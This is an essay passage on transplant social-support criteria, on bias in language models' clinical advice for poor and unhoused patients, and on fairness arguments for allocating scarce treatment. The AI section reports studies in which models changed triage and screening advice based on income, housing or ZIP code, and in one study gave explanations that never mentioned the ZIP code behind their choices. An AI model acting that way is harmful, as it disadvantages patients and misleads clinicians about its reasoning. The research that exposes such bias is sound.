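The evidence doesn't settle the dispute, so much depends on who should bear the burden of proof. Berry, Daniels and Ladin place it on the transplant centre, because a patient who is refused may die and because the requirement weighs most on people who already have poor access to care. Maldonado places it on those who would relax the rule, because listing a patient by mistake may lead to someone else's death.

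### Saving an organ or saving staff time

Berry, Daniels and Ladin accept that scarcity can justify refusing a patient an organ, because the American system is designed to give that organ to another patient. They argue that the same defence fails for staff time and money. If a centre refuses a patient because she would need many hours of a social worker's help, nothing guarantees that those hours will go to someone with a stronger claim, and the savings could end up as profit or leisure.

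This distinction matters because much of the support these patients lack is someone's time. Suppose a liver transplant would succeed for 85% of supported patients and 65% of unsupported ones. A centre with 100 livers would get 20 more successes by giving them all to supported patients than by giving them all to unsupported ones, which is a serious consideration. If a paid helper could raise the unsupported patients' rate to 80%, the difference would fall to 5. Refusing unsupported patients would then prevent few failed transplants and would mainly save the centre the helper's wages.

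Maldonado doubts that a centre could provide help of this kind. A car service can take a patient to hospital, but somebody has to get her out of bed, dressed and to the door on time. Somebody also has to collect new prescriptions, sort the pills and check that she takes them before she sleeps. Maldonado warns that centres are already overstretched and that taking on this work would harm other patients. This is a fair answer, at least in the short run, to the claim that staff time isn't scarce, but a centre with more money could hire more care workers.

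Centres may also be cautious because of how their performance is reported. Without good adjustment for patients' risks, a centre that accepts patients in difficult circumstances may look worse than one that turns them away. OPTN suggests that the measures used to report on centres may need to adjust better for those risks and put more weight on access to transplantation.

The requirement can also intrude on patients' relationships. Berry, Daniels and Ladin point out that some people prefer to live alone, and that a patient who needs a caregiver to survive may have to call on relatives she has good reason to avoid. Maldonado acknowledges that the rule can distort family life. Some couples stay married so that the patient can qualify for a transplant, even though the spouse offers little help. Others divorce so that the patient can claim disability benefits, but still care for each other. As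 a remedy, Maldonado proposes a uniform national standard for judging how well support works, using a tool such as SIPAT.

A uniform standard would keep two centres from reaching opposite decisions about the same patient, but it wouldn't help a patient who has nobody to provide support. Kimberly, Onuh and colleagues note in *Social support criteria in vascularized composite allotransplantation versus solid organ transplantation* (2022) that people with low incomes are also less able to buy a substitute, such as a live-in caregiver or transport to appointments.

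### Isolation as a reason to treat

The philosopher Priest, in *Social support is not the only problematic criterion*, agrees with Berry, Daniels and Ladin that weak evidence can't justify excluding people without social support. Priest extends their argument to people excluded for a psychiatric diagnosis, past drug use or lack of money. Priest would let a centre refuse a patient only on robust evidence that the transplant would probably fail or do her more harm than good. The patient should also have a chance to respond. Someone with past suicide attempts, for example, could show that a new medicine had transformed her health.

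Priest then argues that if committees consider what patients deserve, isolation should count in favour of listing a patient. This extends the "fair innings" argument that a young person has a stronger claim than an old one because she has had fewer years of life. People with close friends and family have already enjoyed one of life's main goods, but isolated people have missed it, and a transplant would give them a chance to have it.

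Priest's argument has problems as a rule for committees. Some people who live alone are content and wouldn't think they had missed anything. To find out whether a patient feels this way, staff would have to ask even more intrusive questions than they do now. Applying the argument also wouldn't reduce the risk that the organ will fail, so committees would need to combine it with some way of looking after the patient.

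### Paid caregivers, lodging and reminders

OPTN's 2021 paper holds that access to life-saving care should not depend on "demonstrating social support or relationships". It recommends that centres instead ask whether a patient can get to appointments and sort her medicines, and then help with whatever she can't do. The social workers' answers three years later suggest that most centres still wanted patients to name a support person.

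Appel proposes that public or private insurance pay for that person. At the prices Appel quotes, a full-time homemaker and a full-time health aide together cost $10,105 a month, or $121,260 a year. That is about 14% of the average bill for a liver transplant ($878,400) and 7% of the average bill for a heart transplant ($1,664,800). Only patients whom centres would otherwise refuse would need the service.

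However, two full-time workers can't provide round-the-clock care. Covering all 168 hours in a week takes just over four aides working 40 hours each, at about $21,600 a month. Centres typically require four weeks to six months of care, which would cost roughly $20,000 to $130,000, or between 2% and 15% of the bill for a liver transplant. These sums are large but not out of proportion to what insurers already pay for the operation.

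Appel offers no data on how patients with hired caregivers fare, which may depend on why support helps. If practical help matters most, as Maldonado's sources suggest, a trained aide might help as much as a sister, or more. But *Investigating the pathways of medication adherence in renal transplant recipients* reports that kidney recipients with more social support adhered better to their medication, and suggests that feeling supported may matter more than the help a patient actually receives. An aide who works shifts may not provide that feeling. Some patients who have always kept people at a distance may also refuse to have a stranger in the house.

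Transplant centres now mostly help caregivers whom patients have already found. In a survey presented by the National Alliance for Caregiving (2026), 70% of centres had a support programme for caregivers. The most common type was group psychosocial support, offered by 38% of centres, while 31% offered financial or employment counselling. Such support may keep some caregivers from giving up. Sankar, Johnson and colleagues describe caregivers' psychological, physical and financial strain in *Caregiver burden in lung transplantation*, and suggest that centres press for government-funded paid leave. Paid leave could also enlarge the pool of caregivers, because friends who can't afford to miss work could then take on the role.

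Lodging near the hospital also helps with housing. *The unsung heroes*, a review of research on lung transplant caregivers, reports that hospitality houses for patients and their caregivers improved access to housing and food and reduced stress, but it doesn't report whether patients who stayed in them lived longer. For a woman whose shelter sends its residents out every morning, a room in such a house might remove the main objection to her living space. She would still need somewhere to live when the stay ended, and she would have to take anti-rejection drugs for the rest of her life.

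The best-tested help for transplant patients is also the cheapest. ConsultantLive's *Electronic Health Interventions Improve Post-Kidney Transplant Medication Adherence* summarises a meta-analysis of eight randomised trials, which found that tools such as phone apps, electronic pillboxes and reminders improved adherence among kidney recipients. It is less certain that these tools save organs. An older review of 41 studies, *A systematic review of immunosuppressant adherence interventions in transplant recipients*, found only three trials with a possible benefit for objective outcomes such as rejection, none of them randomised. Reminders also can't provide the physical help that a patient needs when too weak to get out of bed.

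Some centres could already supply better evidence, because they have made exceptions for patients without a support plan or have listed patients against a social worker's advice. If these centres recorded what help each of these patients received and how long the organ lasted, researchers could compare them with recipients who had a caregiver. The patients would still be a selected group, since a committee saw something promising in each of them. A randomised trial could provide stronger evidence by giving paid care to some patients with weak support and the usual referrals to others.

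## Language models that see a patient's income or housing status

The Barcelona score for HIV patients adds 10 points for unstable housing, a number that anyone can see and dispute. A doctor who pastes a patient's record into a language model and asks what to do gets a recommendation that uses no fixed number of points for housing. Developers train language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text and then to give useful answers. General-purpose models have no single medical target, such as viral suppression or a missed appointment. The word "homeless" can still change a recommendation, but its effect may depend on the rest of the record.

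The hospital may also not know which rule it is applying. One model might treat homelessness as a sign of danger and move the patient up the queue, as risk ranking would, while another might treat it as a sign that treatment will fail. The hospital and the developer may not have chosen either rule, so researchers have to infer the model's rule from its recommendations.

### Changing one phrase

The usual method is a label-swap test. Researchers write a case, such as a 40-year-old patient with vomiting and diarrhoea, and record what the model recommends. They then run the same case again with "patient" changed to "unhoused patient". Since nothing else differs, a consistent change in the recommendations must come from the label. Comparisons of real homeless and housed patients can't establish this, because the two groups also differ in health. (The test resembles causal definitions of fairness,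 which ask whether a decision would change if the patient belonged to another group.)

The change has to be consistent because language models often give different answers to identical text. If a model sends a case to the emergency department 70% of the time, two runs on the same text will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A single changed answer therefore proves little, and researchers need many runs or many cases.

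A label-swap test alone can't show that a difference in answers is a mistake, since a good doctor might also treat the two patients differently. It also can't show that consistent answers are good. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* ran 60 cases under 16 conditions on a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), race, gender and access had no significant effect, but the tool rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were.

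The cases are also artificial. In a three-line description, "unhoused" is one of the few facts the model has, whereas in a real record it might be one entry among hundreds, so the test could overstate the effect. It could also understate it, because a homeless patient's real record probably differs in many other places, such as missed visits and old addresses.

### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

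A study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025 tested whether language models change their medical recommendations when only the patient's background changes. The researchers ran 1,000 emergency cases through nine models with 32 different patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million outputs, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* from Mount Sinai, which led the work. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled high-income, and recommended no further testing more often for those labelled low-income. Patients labelled as unhoused were more likely to be recommended urgent care, invasive procedures and mental-health assessment, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

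*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used 500 cases and 23 labels. The models it tested are now old. They were OpenAI's GPT-4o, tested in September 2024, and eight models with downloadable weights from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Phi families.

The earlier version also shows more clearly how large the differences were. Each model answered four questions about a case: whether it was urgent, how much testing it needed, whether to admit the patient, and whether to assess the patient's mental health. The researchers compared the answers for the labelled groups with the answers for the same cases without a label. The average difference was no more than 2.4% for any model on the first three questions, but ranged from 2.2% to 25% on mental health.

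The unhoused label caused a real but small shift towards urgent care, raising the urgency score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 with all nine models combined. It had a larger effect on some models' scores for other questions. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, had a 13.6% higher score for hospital admission when the patient was unhoused.

The models recommended more care for patients labelled "unhoused" but less testing for those labelled "low-income". A hospital that tried only one of these labels could easily conclude that its model is biased for or against poor patients, depending on which label it chose.

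More care isn't always better, either. AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, describes a test in which ten models recommended more or stronger opioids for unhoused patients in pain, while also rating them as at high risk of addiction. The recommendations don't seem to follow a consistent medical policy, because low-income and unemployed patients also had raised risk scores, but the models recommended fewer opioids for them.

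Omar and colleagues examined cases in which at least five of the nine models recommended a mental-health assessment only after the label was added. Two physicians found no clinical reason for the assessment in any of these cases, including that of the 40-year-old with vomiting and diarrhoea. The researchers then questioned GPT-4o about 40 of its own recommendations of this type. It cited the patient's background for 30 of them, and withdrew 20 of those when challenged. It withdrew 4 of the 10 for which it had not cited the patient's background. The withdrawals are weak evidence that the first answers were wrong, because language models often change their answers when a user objects.

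In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 and found no improvement over GPT-4o, with worse results on several measures.

### A tool that cites the medical literature

Developers might hope to avoid these problems by making a model base its answers on published research, as OpenEvidence does. Tens of thousands of American doctors use OpenEvidence every day. In May 2026, *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* reported the results of asking it the same four questions, using 100 emergency cases and 20 labels.

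OpenEvidence gave consistent answers on triage, testing and treatment. But it recommended mental-health screening in 78–87% of responses about unhoused patients and 22–24% of those about transgender patients, compared with 9% when the case had no label. Screening recommendations probably varied more because guidelines spell out how to triage and treat an emergency but leave more to judgement about whom to screen.

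Screening unhoused patients has some justification, because serious psychiatric disorders are common among chronically homeless people and an emergency visit may be a rare chance to offer them help. The literature that OpenEvidence draws on presumably reflects this. However, the question was whether this patient needed an assessment, and the case was the same with and without the label.

A needless assessment can also do harm if it distracts from the illness that brought the patient in. The British nurse described this problem among human staff, saying that homeless patients' diagnoses usually came back to behaviour or addiction. A hospital that thinks the screening is worthwhile could offer a short version to everyone, which would also find housed patients with unnoticed depression.

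### Postcodes and other clues

A model may also respond to information that only suggests a patient is poor. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, tested three newer models on one set of symptoms: two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. These can be signs of dangerous pressure inside the skull, and anyone who has them needs an urgent examination.

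When Wong stated the patient's circumstances outright, all three models sent poorer patients to the emergency room more often, although the effect was weak in GPT-5.4-mini. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 23% of patients who said they lived in one of the nicer postcodes and 73% of those in public housing, but its average rating of symptom severity stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 63% of patients with private insurance and all patients without insurance.

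Wong then replaced these statements with only an American ZIP code. Across six pairs of rich and poor areas, Gemini sent 75.1% of patients from the poor areas to the emergency room and 63.7% of those from the rich ones. The rate was higher for the poor area in all six pairs. The other two models showed no reliable effect. None of Gemini's 2,100 written explanations mentioned income, cost or location, so a doctor reading them would have seen no sign that the ZIP code mattered.

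A hospital that removes housing status and insurance from the record but leaves the address may therefore still get different advice for poor patients, at least with some models. However, Wong tested only one set of symptoms, and ZIP codes also correlate with race and how urban an area is.

*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested a much wider range of clues on an older model, GPT-4o-mini. Zhang took records of 220 real emergency visits and added one sentence at a time, drawn from 32 pairs of favourable and unfavourable descriptions. In one pair, the patient lived in either a well-resourced neighbourhood or an area with high poverty. Other pairs concerned insurance, missed appointments and transport. The model then rated the urgency of each visit from 1 to 5.

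For about three quarters of the pairs, the favourable and unfavourable sentences led to significantly different ratings. In some pairs, both sentences moved the rating in the same direction. Zhang concludes that the model was reacting to certain words without understanding them. That may be right, but Zhang compared the ratings with those for a record that had no added sentence. Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the patient's favourite sport, would have shown how much the rating moves just because the record is longer.

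Some of the pairs also differed in medically relevant facts. The uninsured patient "reports delaying care due to cost concerns", and an illness left untreated for longer may well be more urgent, so a different rating for that patient isn't clear evidence of bias. The sentences about neighbourhood poverty are a cleaner test of bias.

*Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?* (Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz, 2025) is a study of epilepsy that gave six leading models of late 2025 two cases, each in a rich and a poor version, and scored the answers against guidelines. The models diagnosed epilepsy correctly in 58% of runs for a male banker from Texas and in 13% for an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes. The two patients also differ in sex, origin and immigration status, so the study can't show how much of the gap was due to poverty.

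The second epilepsy case is more directly relevant to adherence. A patient who said she took her medicine as prescribed had a seizure, and the guidelines called for a change in treatment. The models recommended the change in 63% of runs when she was described as an investment banker and 38% when she was described as an unemployed woman in tattered clothes. They may have given less weight to the unemployed woman's statement that she took her medicine, since it makes little sense to change a drug that a patient isn't taking. That would resemble the reasoning of the doctors who withheld HIV drugs in the 1990s, but the study didn't test this explanation.

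### Checking the choice against what happened

Most label-swap tests include no independent measure of which answer was better for the patient. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center found one for emergency triage in a 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. As Alexander (2026) describes in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, they took real emergency records from two American hospitals and paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, although only one in each pair later got worse. Each model had to choose which patient should be seen first.

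In well over half of cases with neutral clinical information, the models picked the patient who later deteriorated. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and counted how often the model switched to the other patient. They made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail.

Calling the patient a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and both sets of records, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

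In the study, stigmatising wording caused more harmful switches than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Both versions gave the model the same facts, so better prediction can't justify that difference. A model that gives frequent visitors lower priority might still be right more often than wrong, because they may, on average, be less likely to deteriorate on any given visit. The test wouldn't show this because the researchers added the detail to patients who did get worse.

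The result for insurance is reassuring, but insurance is only a rough sign of poverty, and many poor patients' records contain the other details. The Camden programme looked for people who kept returning to hospital and had social problems, and a busy doctor might well call them frequent visitors. One tool might also recommend a psychiatric assessment because a woman is unhoused, and at her next visit another tool might move her down the queue because that assessment is in her record. Nobody has shown that this happens, and the findings behind the two steps come from different models.

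None of these experiments required a model to give a scarce treatment to the patient most likely to complete it. Jarrett's test comes closest because the models had to choose between two people, but they were judging who was in more danger. It is still unknown whether a language model would give the last place in the hypothetical clinic to the tenant or the woman in the shelter.

### When the recommendation should change

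It is sometimes good medicine to recommend different treatments to patients because their housing differs. Suppose two drugs work equally well against the same infection. Drug A must be refrigerated and is taken once a day, while drug B keeps at room temperature but is taken three times a day. Drug A is the better choice for most people, but drug B is better for someone without a fridge. A model that recommended drug A to everyone would pass a simple label-swap test, but the drug would spoil for patients who couldn't refrigerate it.

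In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), reviewers first decide whether the ideal answer should differ between the two versions of a question, then compare the actual answers and judge whether the pair shows bias. Under this method, a model can fail by giving different answers to patients who need the same care, or the same answer to patients who need different care. OpenEvidence's unchanging treatment recommendations could therefore be a weakness in some cases. For example, a patient who is well enough to recover in bed at home may need admission if she is instead staying in a shelter that closes every morning.

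*Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers* tested models that read messages from HIV patients and identify what might stop them from taking their drugs. Adding the patient's race or gender changed the answer in nearly a fifth of cases. Reviewers may disagree about the ideal answer in such cases. The paper argues that the change can be beneficial because barriers may differ between social groups. That is a reasonable point about groups, but the patient's message hadn't changed. A model that infers a barrier from her race or gender may offer help she doesn't need or overlook the problem she wrote about.

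Wong considers a similar defence of sending poor patients to the emergency room. An uninsured patient may be unable to see a specialist next week, and American emergency departments have to treat people whether or not they can pay. Wong accepts that the referral may be right, but objects that the model assumed from a ZIP code that the patient lacked access to care, and did so without telling the patient. The richer patients also had symptoms that needed urgent attention, and the model sent too few of them to the emergency room, so in this example at least, the poorer patients got the better advice.

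A more informative test would vary the label and the practical barrier separately. For the two drugs, researchers would need four versions of the case.

| Patient | Model that responds to the barrier | Model that responds to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Rents a flat, working fridge | Drug A | Drug A |
| Rents a flat, no fridge | Drug B | Drug A |
| Lives in a shelter, use of a fridge | Drug A | Drug B |
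| Lives in a shelter, no fridge | Drug B | Drug B |

An ordinary label swap compares a tenant with a shelter resident without specifying whether either has a fridge. If the recommendation changes from drug A to drug B, the change could reflect a sensible inference about storage or a generalization about homeless people. The two middle rows separate these explanations. Researchers could add a fifth version that mentions the shelter but not a fridge, where the best response would be to ask whether the patient has one.

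The test should also record whether the patient still gets effective treatment. Changing the drug, the size of the supply or the place of delivery is still an attempt to treat her, but recommending no treatment because she probably won't finish it is not, even if the model describes both as adapting care to her circumstances. If drug B were less effective than drug A, the choice would be harder, and the patient might prefer to take drug A and store it in the pharmacy's fridge.

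Outcome data could help settle such cases if researchers choose the outcome carefully. Jarrett's team used deterioration, which shows which patients were in danger. If researchers instead checked recommendations against past treatment success, a model that recommended against treating shelter residents might look accurate, because those patients did worse when treatment was delivered in the usual way.

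Instructing a model to ignore social circumstances has had mixed results. Wong added a sentence telling the models to judge urgency regardless of occupation, insurance or address. It removed Claude's 37-point gap between insured and uninsured patients, but only halved Gemini's gap between rich and poor ZIP codes. In the epilepsy study, a request to set aside irrelevant facts narrowed the gap in diagnosis from 45 to 27 points across the six models. For the poor patient, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 0% to 100%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 30% to 0%. A hospital would therefore have to test the instruction on the model it uses.

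Such an instruction makes sense for triage, which depends on how dangerous the symptoms are. In prescribing, it could stop the model from recommending the drug that keeps at room temperature. A hospital could instead tell the model to state any practical barrier it assumes and ask whether the patient faces it. The woman in the shelter could then answer that she has no fridge but that a nurse visits on weekdays.

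## Is it unfair to give less to patients whom poverty makes harder to treat?

If the estimates for the hypothetical clinic are right, there is a simple argument for giving the last place to the tenant:

1. A hospital should give a scarce treatment to the patients for whom it will do the most good.
2. Facts about income and housing improve the hospital's estimate of how much good the treatment will do.
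3. The hospital should therefore use those facts to decide whom to treat.

The health economist Alan Williams defended the first premise in a reply published with the philosopher John Harris's *QALYfying the value of life* (1987). Williams held that an improvement in health has the same value whoever gets it, and that everyone has a responsibility to use limited resources to do the most good, even if this means discriminating between patients. This principle doesn't rank patients lower for being poor, since it would put the woman in the shelter ahead of the tenant if she stood to gain more.

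The second premise is roughly true, although social data often add little to a model's overall accuracy. Hospital records also show how patients did with treatment, not how much they gained from it. To focus on the moral question, suppose the disease kills everyone who goes untreated and "success" means survival. The treatment then raises the tenant's chance of surviving by 80 percentage points and the woman's by 60.

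Even so, the conclusion follows only if a hospital may use any fact that improves its estimates. Some critics say it may not, and others deny that a hospital should simply do the most good.

### Adding to an earlier wrong

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that acting on a prediction can be wrong even if the prediction is accurate. In one of Hellman's examples, a woman called Amy has suffered domestic abuse. Abused women are more likely than others to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that matches its prices to risk will charge her more. The abuse then also costs Amy money, partly because of the insurer's choice.

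In Hellman's terms, the insurer compounds an injustice, because it takes a wrong, or the direct effects of a wrong, as its reason for acting, and its action leaves the victim worse off. Both conditions must hold. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, recounts another of Hellman's examples, in which someone opens a business near a competitor struggling after a robbery. The new business makes the competitor's losses worse, but it compounds the injustice of the robbery only if the owner opened it because the competitor was struggling.

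Suppose the woman lives in the shelter because a landlord evicted her illegally. The clinic would compound that injustice if it ranked her below the tenant because of where she lives, but not if it drew lots and she lost.

More accurate data wouldn't answer this objection, because it applies even if the clinic has judged the woman correctly. Changing the predictors may not help either. Hellman imagines a lender that stops using income because racial discrimination has lowered some applicants' pay, and uses credit history, health and marital status instead. Discrimination may have affected all of those too. Similarly, a clinic that replaced housing status with missed appointments might still be penalising the woman for the eviction.

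Hellman argues that if a decision would compound an injustice, that is a reason against it, but one that other reasons can outweigh. It may make a difference only between candidates who are nearly equal. The clinic wouldn't need proof that the eviction was illegal, only good grounds to suspect an injustice, although the reason is weaker when the evidence is weaker.

One reply is that somebody else has to bear the loss. Hellman suggests that an insurer could charge all its customers slightly more so that Amy pays an average price. A clinic with one place can't spread the loss this way. If it chooses the woman, the tenant goes untreated and dies, although he did nothing to cause her eviction. He may also be a victim of injustice, for instance if he became ill because an employer exposed him to chemicals it knew were dangerous.

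Another reply is that injustice also affects people's bodies. A patient may have damaged kidneys because for years she couldn't afford drugs for high blood pressure. A surgeon who ignored her kidneys to avoid compounding that injustice might kill her. Hellman can answer that the danger of surgery outweighs the reason against taking her kidneys into account. That is a good answer, but it means that the principle applies to social and medical predictors alike whenever they have unjust causes.

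The principle also seems to distinguish between patients who should be treated alike. A woman who lost her home in an accidental fire has suffered a misfortune, not an injustice, so Hellman's argument doesn't protect her, though Hellman leaves open whether people should avoid compounding misfortunes too. It would be odd for a clinic to give the evicted woman a stronger claim than the woman whose home burned down, and to do so the clinic would have to investigate how each patient became homeless.

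Eidelson offers an explanation that covers both women. In each of Hellman's examples, someone makes things worse for people already badly off through no fault of their own, and many would think that bad whatever the history. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, likewise suspects that some of the principle's appeal comes from elsewhere, in this case from a separate duty of proportionality.

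Eidelson's own objection is that choosing the people with the best prospects tends to favour groups that already have advantages, which deepens inequality between groups over time. His main example is race in the United States, but poverty could work in a similar way. If hospitals pass over poor patients, some will stay ill and lose their jobs, and their children will grow up poorer.

This argument depends on whether selecting more disadvantaged people helps them. Eidelson imagines a bank that relaxes its lending rules, after which many of the new borrowers default and end up worse off than if they had never borrowed. The medical equivalent would be a treatment that harms patients who don't finish it.

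### Double jeopardy

In a 1987 article, Harris attacked the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which health economists use to measure the benefit of treatment. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY and a year in poorer health as less. *Healthcare Allocation Without Disability Discrimination* gives the example of paraplegia with a score of 0.55. Extending the life of someone with paraplegia by ten years would then produce 5.5 QALYs, compared with 10 for someone in full health.

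Harris objected that a hospital that tries to maximize QALYs puts disabled people in "double jeopardy", because their first misfortune becomes the reason for a second and possibly worse one. For example, a woman loses the use of her legs in an accident. When she later needs treatment to save her life, the hospital prefers another patient because her disability lowers the value it assigns to her remaining years.

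Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson defended QALYs in 1995. According to *QALYs and the original position*, a set of notes for a Pomona College philosophy course, they pointed out that QALYs often favour people in poor health when a treatment improves quality of life, because those patients have more room for improvement. They accepted that disabled patients could lose out when the treatment saves lives, but argued that this was fair. They used the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" test, under which a rule is fair if people would choose it without knowing who they would turn out to be.

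In an example from Singer and colleagues, two men need the same heart. Otto would live another 20 years with it and Richard another 38. The notes include a calculation that Singer and colleagues did not make. Someone with an even chance of being either man can expect 0.5 × 38 = 19 years if the heart goes to Richard, but 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 38 = 14.5 years if the hospital tosses a coin. A self-interested person would therefore choose the rule that favours Richard.

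The same reasoning supports giving the place to the tenant. Someone equally likely to be either patient has a 40% chance of surviving if the tenant gets the place, and a 35% chance if the clinic decides by tossing a coin.

Harris replied that Otto and Richard have an equal interest in continuing to live, so nobody behind the veil could say that one of them has more at stake. Harris also objected that people behind a veil might choose something unjust, such as slavery, so their agreement to a rule doesn't make it fair. *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance* continued the defence of QALYs.

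Rawls himself thought that people behind the veil would choose the rule with the best worst outcome, rather than the one with the best average result. This standard doesn't decide between Otto and Richard, because one of them dies under either rule. It might favor giving the place to the woman in the shelter rather than the tenant, because being homeless and then dying of the disease is arguably worse than having a home and dying of it. The veil test can therefore settle the matter only if people first agree on how much risk those behind it would accept.

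Harris's objection applies to poverty only in part. The QALY method counts each year of a disabled person's life as worth less than a year of someone else's, whereas the clinic values the woman's survival as highly as the tenant's but thinks it less likely. Harris also writes that people who lack money, friends or good health are no less entitled to care. This would forbid a hospital from preferring the tenant because his life is more comfortable, but it doesn't clearly forbid preferring him because treatment is more likely to save him.

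Harris's own view may even favour the tenant. Harris thinks that when a hospital can't save everyone, its first duty is to save as many lives as possible. A hospital with 100 places would save 80 people if it gave them all to tenants, and 60 if it gave them all to shelter residents. Williams nevertheless took Harris to mean that patients have an equal right to be kept alive however poor their prognosis. The two views are hard to hold together, because a hospital that ignores prognosis will sometimes save fewer people than it could have.

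The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Health Care Rationing* also notes that disability is by definition connected to a person's health, whereas poverty is connected to it only contingently. In one respect, this strengthens the poor patient's complaint. A disability may limit how well a drug works in someone's body, but the woman's body responds to the drug as well as the tenant's does. Her chances are lower because she lacks things that money could buy. The contrast isn't absolute, because much of the burden of disability also comes from other people's attitudes and from places built without disabled people in mind.

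### Equal claims and fair chances

A patient might accept that the tenant is more likely to survive and still think that she herself should have some chance of treatment. The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness supports her. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that Broome regards some reasons for helping a person as duties owed to that person, which he calls claims. In his view, fairness requires people to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength.

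If two patients have equal claims to a treatment that can't be divided, the result will be unfair whoever gets it. Giving it to neither would be perfectly fair, but it would waste the treatment. A lottery is a compromise that leaves the outcome unequal but treats the patients equally in one respect, by giving them the same chance.

Whether the tenant and the woman have equal claims depends on what they have a claim to, a point Piller makes about young and old patients. If sick people have a claim to medical treatment, these two have equal claims, since they have the same disease. If they have a claim to the benefit of treatment, the woman's is weaker, because she can expect to benefit less. Broome's theory leaves open which description is right.

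Broome also thinks that people with weaker claims deserve some chance. A weighted lottery can provide this while giving better odds to people with stronger claims. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects with a case in which one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save a little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery gives the second person about one chance in a thousand. Hooker sees no reason to take even that risk with the first person's life, and thinks it completely fair to give her the medicine.

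Piller agrees that a lottery would be wrong when claims are very unequal, and argues that Broome's theory doesn't require one then. But Piller defends lotteries between people whose claims are nearly equal. Suppose two colleagues finish a job early and only one may go home. It seems fair to let chance decide, even if one did slightly more of the work.

Proposals to give patients fair chances vary. Davies distinguishes an equal chance of being selected from an equal chance of survival. The two differ in practice because the woman would benefit less from a place. The table applies several rules to 100 pairs of patients like the tenant and the woman, with one place for each pair.

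| Rule | Woman's chance of the place | Tenant's chance of surviving | Woman's chance of surviving | Survivors per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always treat the tenant | 0% | 80% | 0% | 80 |
| Lottery weighted by chance of success | 43% | 46% | 26% | 71 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 40% | 30% | 70 |
| Lottery that equalises survival | 57% | 34% | 34% | 69 |

Each lottery saves about ten fewer lives per 100 pairs than always treating the tenant. For a coin toss, the loss is always half the gap between the two patients' chances, so it would be two lives per 100 pairs if the woman's chance were 76% and 35 if it were 10%.

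Philosophers who favour giving people fair chances generally accept that fairness should give way when it would sacrifice too much good. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five anyway because the extra good outweighs the unfairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals that adjust patients' odds of treatment instead. Dan Brock would give a somewhat lower chance to a patient who can expect less benefit, and Frances Kamm would let factors such as urgency and age affect the odds.

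There is no agreed threshold for how much more one patient must benefit to justify treating them first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people tend to favour the patient who would benefit more when the difference is enormous, and to find that preference arbitrary when it is small. The difference between surviving a few weeks and several decades is enormous, while the gap between 80% and 60% survival falls somewhere in between. Ten extra deaths per 100 pairs is a lot to accept for a fair procedure, but a rule that gives shelter residents no chance of treatment is also hard to defend to the 60 in every 100 whom treatment would have saved.

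Lazenby (2014) gives lotteries a smaller role. On this view, a hospital should first make the outcome as fair as it can, and a lottery adds to fairness only if the fairest options are tied. If the two patients have equal claims, the outcome is equally unfair whoever gets the place, so a lottery is still needed for fairness. If the tenant's claim is even slightly stronger, the fairer outcome is to give the tenant the place without a lottery.

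### Judging one woman by other shelter residents

The woman could also complain that the 60% is the survival rate of other people who lived in shelters, and that she may be more organised than most of them.

The obvious reply is that all prediction relies on group averages, including a doctor's estimate of stroke risk from a patient's blood pressure. If it is unfair to judge patients this way, medicine would have to give up prediction altogether.

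This reply succeeds against the general complaint, but housing differs from blood pressure, which contributes to strokes directly. Living in a shelter affects treatment indirectly, by making a patient more likely to lack a phone or a safe place for her medicine, and a clinic can ask about those things.

Suppose that 50 of every 100 shelter residents have a locker and a phone, and that 80% of them survive with treatment, the same rate as the tenants. The other 50 have neither, and 40% of them survive. The average is 60%, but on these figures nobody in the shelter has a 60% chance. A clinic that uses the average turns away 50 people who would do as well as the tenants, though it could have identified them by asking whether they had a locker and a phone.

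The same standard applies to medical predictors. A doctor who refused someone surgery because of one high blood pressure reading, without repeating it, would also be relying on weak evidence when better evidence was easy to get. The standard is more demanding for housing because a housing entry in a patient's records is often very weak evidence of what that patient can manage.

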